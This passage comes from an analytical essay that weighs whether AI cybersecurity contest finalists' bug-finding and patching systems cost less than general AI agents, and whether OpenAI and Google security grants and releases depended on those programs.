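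None of the three competitors in the podcast says he wouldn't have built such a system without the competition. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits had been applying machine learning to security for about seven years, and Nighswander had helped win DARPA's earlier contest in 2016. They would very likely have kept automating the search for bugs. But they might not have spent two years on a complete system that also writes patches and runs unattended, since that takes a large team and no customer was asking for it.

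### Are the finalists' systems cheaper?

If the finalists' systems found similar bugs for much less money, the contest would have a further benefit, because the organizations that need help most have the least to spend. Cybersecurity Dive reports lower cost as an advantage the finalists have over Anthropic and OpenAI. Its evidence is mainly Brunson's estimate that a search with Claude would cost $50,000 to $75,000. He doesn't say how much code that search would cover or how many bugs one of the finalists' systems would find for less. His company, Trail of Bits, built one of those systems, and Theori sells another. The article describes no test of both kinds of tool on the same code.

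The finalists' systems weren't especially cheap to run in the contest. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on 48 challenges, or roughly $2,150 per challenge, and Trail of Bits spent about $825 per challenge. The later test of Atlantis on a single computer cost far less, at most $50 in model use per project, but nobody has reported what a general agent would have found for the same money.

In the 2025 experiment, which compared agents on repairs alone, Zhang and colleagues spent less on the general agent, Claude Code, than on the small patching agent from Atlantis. Models for the Atlantis agent cost $221.69, or about $7 for each flaw correctly repaired, while Claude Code cost $119.53, or less than $4 per correct repair. Most of the researchers came from finalist teams, so they had no obvious reason to make their own agent look expensive. However, the amounts are too small to matter to most users,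 and the experiment leaves out the search for flaws, which is the source of Brunson's large bills.

Combining models with older tools probably saves money on the search. Kilian and Ingram write that continuously scanning large codebases with the most advanced models costs too much for most projects, while fuzzing finds and confirms many flaws without a model. They work for Google, which has its own service to promote, but they have no stake in the finalists. Their argument supports the finalists' general approach more than any particular system. Anyone can combine a free fuzzer with a programming agent, and Google now does so for open-source projects at no charge.

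It is also doubtful that the two kinds of tool find "similar bugs". The contest systems look mostly for crashes, while newer models can also find mistakes in a program's logic. Theori's claim to have matched Mythos on known flaws concerns Xint, its commercial product, so it is weak evidence about the code Theori released for free. A useful comparison would run both kinds of tool on the same projects with the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws and the hours people spent checking the reports.

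### The grants and Magika

Among OpenAI's early grants, only the Berkeley research on planted instructions has enough evidence to judge whether it depended on the program. It had eight other funders, so it would probably have happened anyway, though the grant could still have let the group start earlier or run more experiments. Bernadett-Shapiro's workshop for investigators may be a better case for the program, because a small grant can determine whether one person has time to teach. The case is weakest for the 2026 credits, because they went to established companies.

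At most, Google's initiative led to Magika's public release, and Google might have released it anyway. A few months earlier, Google had released RETVec, another small model from Gmail, when it had no initiative to announce.
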